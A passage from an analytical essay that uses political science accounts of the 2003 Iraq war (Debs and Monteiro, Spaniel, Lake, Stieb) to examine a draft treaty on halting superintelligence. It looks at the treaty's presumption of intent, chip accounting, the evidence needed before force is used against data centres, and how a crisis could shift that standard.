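Debs and Monteiro, two political scientists then at Yale, argue that the war can be explained without assuming that anyone was irrational. They say the United States invaded mainly to stop a suspected nuclear programme. A nuclear-armed Iraq would have been nearly immune to attack, while the United States expected to lose little in a war against a non-nuclear Iraq. If the United States could have seen any attempt to build a bomb, its threat to attack would have deterred Iraq. Because it could not, it might attack a country that was not building one, which Debs and Monteiro call a mistaken war.

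A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how often this could happen. The United States loses 10 if it goes to war and 100 if Iraq gets a bomb. Iraq spends 5 to build a bomb and gains 20 from it only if the United States does not attack. If Iraq never built a bomb, the United States would have no reason to attack, so Iraq would be tempted to build one. If Iraq always built one, the United States would always attack, and Iraq would waste its money. In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably. Iraq builds 10 per cent of the time, which leaves the United States indifferent between attacking and waiting, and the United States attacks 75 per cent of the time, which leaves Iraq indifferent between building and not building. Because the United States cannot tell whether Iraq has built a bomb, nine out of ten attacks hit an Iraq that has not.

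Debs and Monteiro explain the timing of the war by the attacks of 11 September 2001, which made American leaders trust their intelligence agencies less and worry that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists. They compare this with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice-President Dick Cheney, which treated unlikely but terrible events as if they were certain. This implies that leaving a real programme alone would be at least 100 times as bad as attacking it. Debs and Monteiro also argue that the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme, because North Korea could have done enormous damage to American allies with conventional weapons.

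Spaniel objects that by March 2003 the uncertainty was shrinking. The troops in Kuwait had convinced Saddam that the United States was serious, and Iraq had become more open, but Bush ignored the change. Spaniel adds that inspections not only provide information but also close off the cheapest places to build a weapon, which makes building one more expensive and a promise not to build one more believable. Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix's reports to the Council were still ambiguous, and that even if Washington had known in March that Iraq had no programme, it might have gone to war because it doubted that it would detect one later.

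Spaniel's argument is stronger on the evidence available at the time. Debs and Monteiro's explanation depends on fear of a nuclear bomb, and the nuclear search was the most conclusive part of the inspections. Permanent monitoring was also meant to address fear of a later programme. Their reply works only if American leaders had already decided that monitoring would fail, in which case no report from Blix or ElBaradei could have changed their minds.

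David Lake, another political scientist, gives more weight to misjudgement. In Debs and Monteiro's summary, he argues that states always have trouble obtaining information and trusting each other's promises, so these problems alone cannot explain why the United States attacked Iraq rather than another country. He says Washington failed to seek the best information about what the war would cost and ignored evidence that the weapons programmes had ended, while Saddam misjudged American resolve and sent mixed signals to his various enemies. On this account, better inspections might not have helped, because the people reading the reports had already made up their minds. Debs and Monteiro answer that Saddam had reasons to gamble, since he hoped that France or Russia would prevent the war or that casualties would turn the American public against it.

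Other scholars doubt that weapons were the main motive. Stieb divides the field into a "security school", which thinks the Bush administration was trying to protect the United States after September 2001, and a "hegemony school", which thinks it was trying to preserve American dominance. Ahsan Butt, in the hegemony school, argues that the United States wanted to restore its reputation for overwhelming power and chose Iraq because it was weak and unpopular. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, later wrote that he doubted weapons were the principal cause of the war.

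The two schools also disagree about the inspections. The historian Melvyn Leffler, in the security school, thinks that Bush was genuinely testing whether Iraq would disarm and decided on war only in January 2003. Michael Mazarr argues that the administration had committed itself to Saddam's downfall by the end of 2001, long before it made a formal decision. Stieb agrees with Mazarr and thinks that the administration set a standard so high that the inspections were almost certain to fail. More documents may not settle the matter, since Leffler and Butt both cite Tony Blair's letters to Bush but interpret them differently. Leffler sees a plan to press Iraq to disarm, while Butt sees an early agreement on war.

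Stieb suggests that the hegemony school best explains why the United States chose Iraq, and the security school why it acted when it did. A faster and more complete Iraqi disclosure in December might have prevented the war if Leffler is right, but if Mazarr and Stieb are right, it would mainly have made the war harder to justify and perhaps left the United States with fewer allies. Blix thought the realistic alternative was continued containment, though he knew Washington disliked it and admitted that the Council might have grown tired of it.

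### The presumption of intent in the draft treaty

An AI inspectorate would face the same problem of proving an absence. Under Article II of the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, anyone who develops AI beyond the training limits without explicit authorisation from the treaty's agency "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

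Under the presumption, an attacker does not have to prove what the developers wanted. Proving it might be impossible, since they could always claim to be building a medical tool. The drafters also worry that even developers with good intentions might create superintelligence by accident.

The Al Samoud 2 missile shows how the presumption could work in a marginal case. The missile exceeded its limit by up to 22 per cent, and inspectors ordered its destruction for that reason, without having to decide what Iraq planned to do with it. A training run 22 per cent over the limit of 10^24 FLOP would use about 40 per cent of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model already in use. Under the draft, the run's developers would count as trying to build something that could kill everyone, and a member could respond with force if it judged the response necessary and proportionate.

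The drafters could achieve most of what they want without a claim about anyone's aims by basing remedies on how far a run exceeded the limit and what the model can do. A small overrun might bring an order to stop and hand over the model, with force reserved for much larger runs or for developers who refused. If the presumption stays, the accused should be able to rebut it. Article IV already requires a government that discovers an illegal run to halt and report it, but does not make the report evidence of innocent intent.

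Even with the presumption, inspectors would still need to establish that an illegal run had taken place, and missing chips could mislead them as the missing growth medium misled people about Iraq. By the arithmetic used earlier for standoffs, a thousand unaccounted-for H100s could complete more than 15 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year. A frightened government might announce that its rival could be training 15 forbidden models, even if the chips had been scrapped. The agency should publish such figures as upper limits, along with its best estimate of where the chips went.

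AI inspectors would have one advantage over Blix. If they could account for almost every chip in a country, they could calculate the largest training run that the missing chips could support. They could not calculate a similar limit for secret research. Each search's chance of finding a hidden data centre might resemble the 30 per cent case, and its chance of finding hidden research the 5 per cent case or worse. Governments would then remain almost as suspicious of secret research as they were before the inspectors arrived. Scher writes that countries need "justified confidence in compliance", which they may be able to get for large training runs long before they can get it for research.

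### What evidence would justify an attack

Article XII requires "credible evidence" before a member uses force, but does not define the phrase. Governments would interpret it very differently depending on how dangerous they think AI is. The table below assumes that an attack on a data centre would stop the run and kill 1,000 people. If the target has nuclear weapons, it adds a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills 100 million. All the numbers are illustrative.

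| Chance that a hidden run kills everyone | Target | Expected deaths from attacking | Expected deaths from ignoring a real run | Probability that justifies attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Small state | 1,000 | 800,000 | About 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Nuclear-armed state | 1,001,000 | 800,000 | None |
| 1 in 5 million | Small state | 1,000 | 1,600 | About 63% |
| 1 in 5 million | Nuclear-armed state | 1,001,000 | 1,600 | None |

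A government in the top row would attack a small state on little more than a rumour, while a less worried ally would attack only if a violation was more likely than not. Neither would attack a nuclear power. This matches Debs and Monteiro's explanation of why the United States attacked Iraq but not North Korea. Their theory also predicts more preventive wars when information is poor and the other side could gain a great deal of power quickly. Superintelligence could produce both conditions. A government that put the chance of extinction much higher than 1 in 10,000 might attack even a nuclear power.

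A serious argument for a low standard of proof is that the world survived the mistaken invasion of Iraq, though Iraqis suffered terribly, and might not survive a missed superintelligence project. But repeated false alarms would damage the treaty. States that saw innocent members bombed would have less reason to admit inspectors or stay in the treaty, so a low standard might prevent one dangerous project and drive several more into hiding.

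Suspected states would want a standard they could satisfy by their own actions. In 2003, Iraq could have met the demand for proof only with records it had probably destroyed. On 7 March, Blix offered Council members a working document that grouped the unresolved questions and listed what Iraq could do to resolve each group. Iraq had lacked such a list until then, and the war began 12 days later. An AI agency could publish such a list on the day it raised a concern. For missing chips, it might accept serial numbers, a witnessed inventory or the wreckage.

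The standard of evidence should also be higher for an attack than for an inspection. An inspection does far less harm, so modest suspicion is enough to justify one. Before an attack, the agency could require physical evidence of a large cluster, such as its heat or electricity use, from at least two independent sources. A government's refusal to admit inspectors should count as evidence, but it should not be enough on its own to justify an attack, because an innocent government may have military secrets in the building.

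Waiting would be easier in one way for an AI coalition than it was for the United States in 2003, because aircraft and missiles could threaten a data centre for months without 100,000 soldiers in a neighbouring country. But the suspected training run might finish while the coalition waited. If the host stopped the chips and let observers confirm it, inspectors could take months over the remaining questions, as Blix wanted to do in Iraq. Scher and colleagues would also start with diplomacy and sanctions and escalate as the danger grew, but they list covert state projects among the ways their proposed agreement could fail.

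### How a shock could change the standard

The attacks of September 2001 changed how much risk American leaders would accept and which of their colleagues they listened to. Iraq had no part in the attacks, which did not change the evidence about its weapons. Donald Rumsfeld, Paul Wolfowitz and other future officials had signed public letters in the late 1990s calling for regime change in Iraq. According to Leffler, the administration made no serious move to overthrow Saddam in its first nine months, although several of the signatories held senior posts. After the attacks, they had a plan ready that seemed to fit the new mood, because it treated hostile states with dangerous weapons as a threat the United States could no longer tolerate.

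A disaster involving AI could have a similar effect even if it came nowhere near causing human extinction. Suppose terrorists used an existing model to help design a pathogen and killed several thousand people. Governments would look for ready-made plans, and one of them would be a treaty to halt superintelligence. It would address the public's fear better than the kind of attack that had occurred. The annotated treaty's drafters accept that nobody can stop people from using powerful models whose weights are already public, so their treaty might not have prevented the disaster that led governments to adopt it.

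The shock could also help those who want to race. If a rival country announced a breakthrough, they might be the ones with a plan ready, and they could present any halt as surrender. Which group benefits may depend less on the event itself than on who is already in office and what they have been proposing.

This is a reason to settle the standard of evidence before a crisis, when nobody knows who the first suspect will be. A frightened government will tend to see a missed violation as more dangerous than it did before the crisis, and will accept weaker evidence for an attack. It may also adopt only part of a plan. Before the invasion of Iraq, the State Department organised detailed studies of how to govern the country afterwards, but the officials who ran the occupation largely ignored them. After an AI disaster, governments could adopt the treaty's permission to attack without the inspections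 and the council meant to restrain it.
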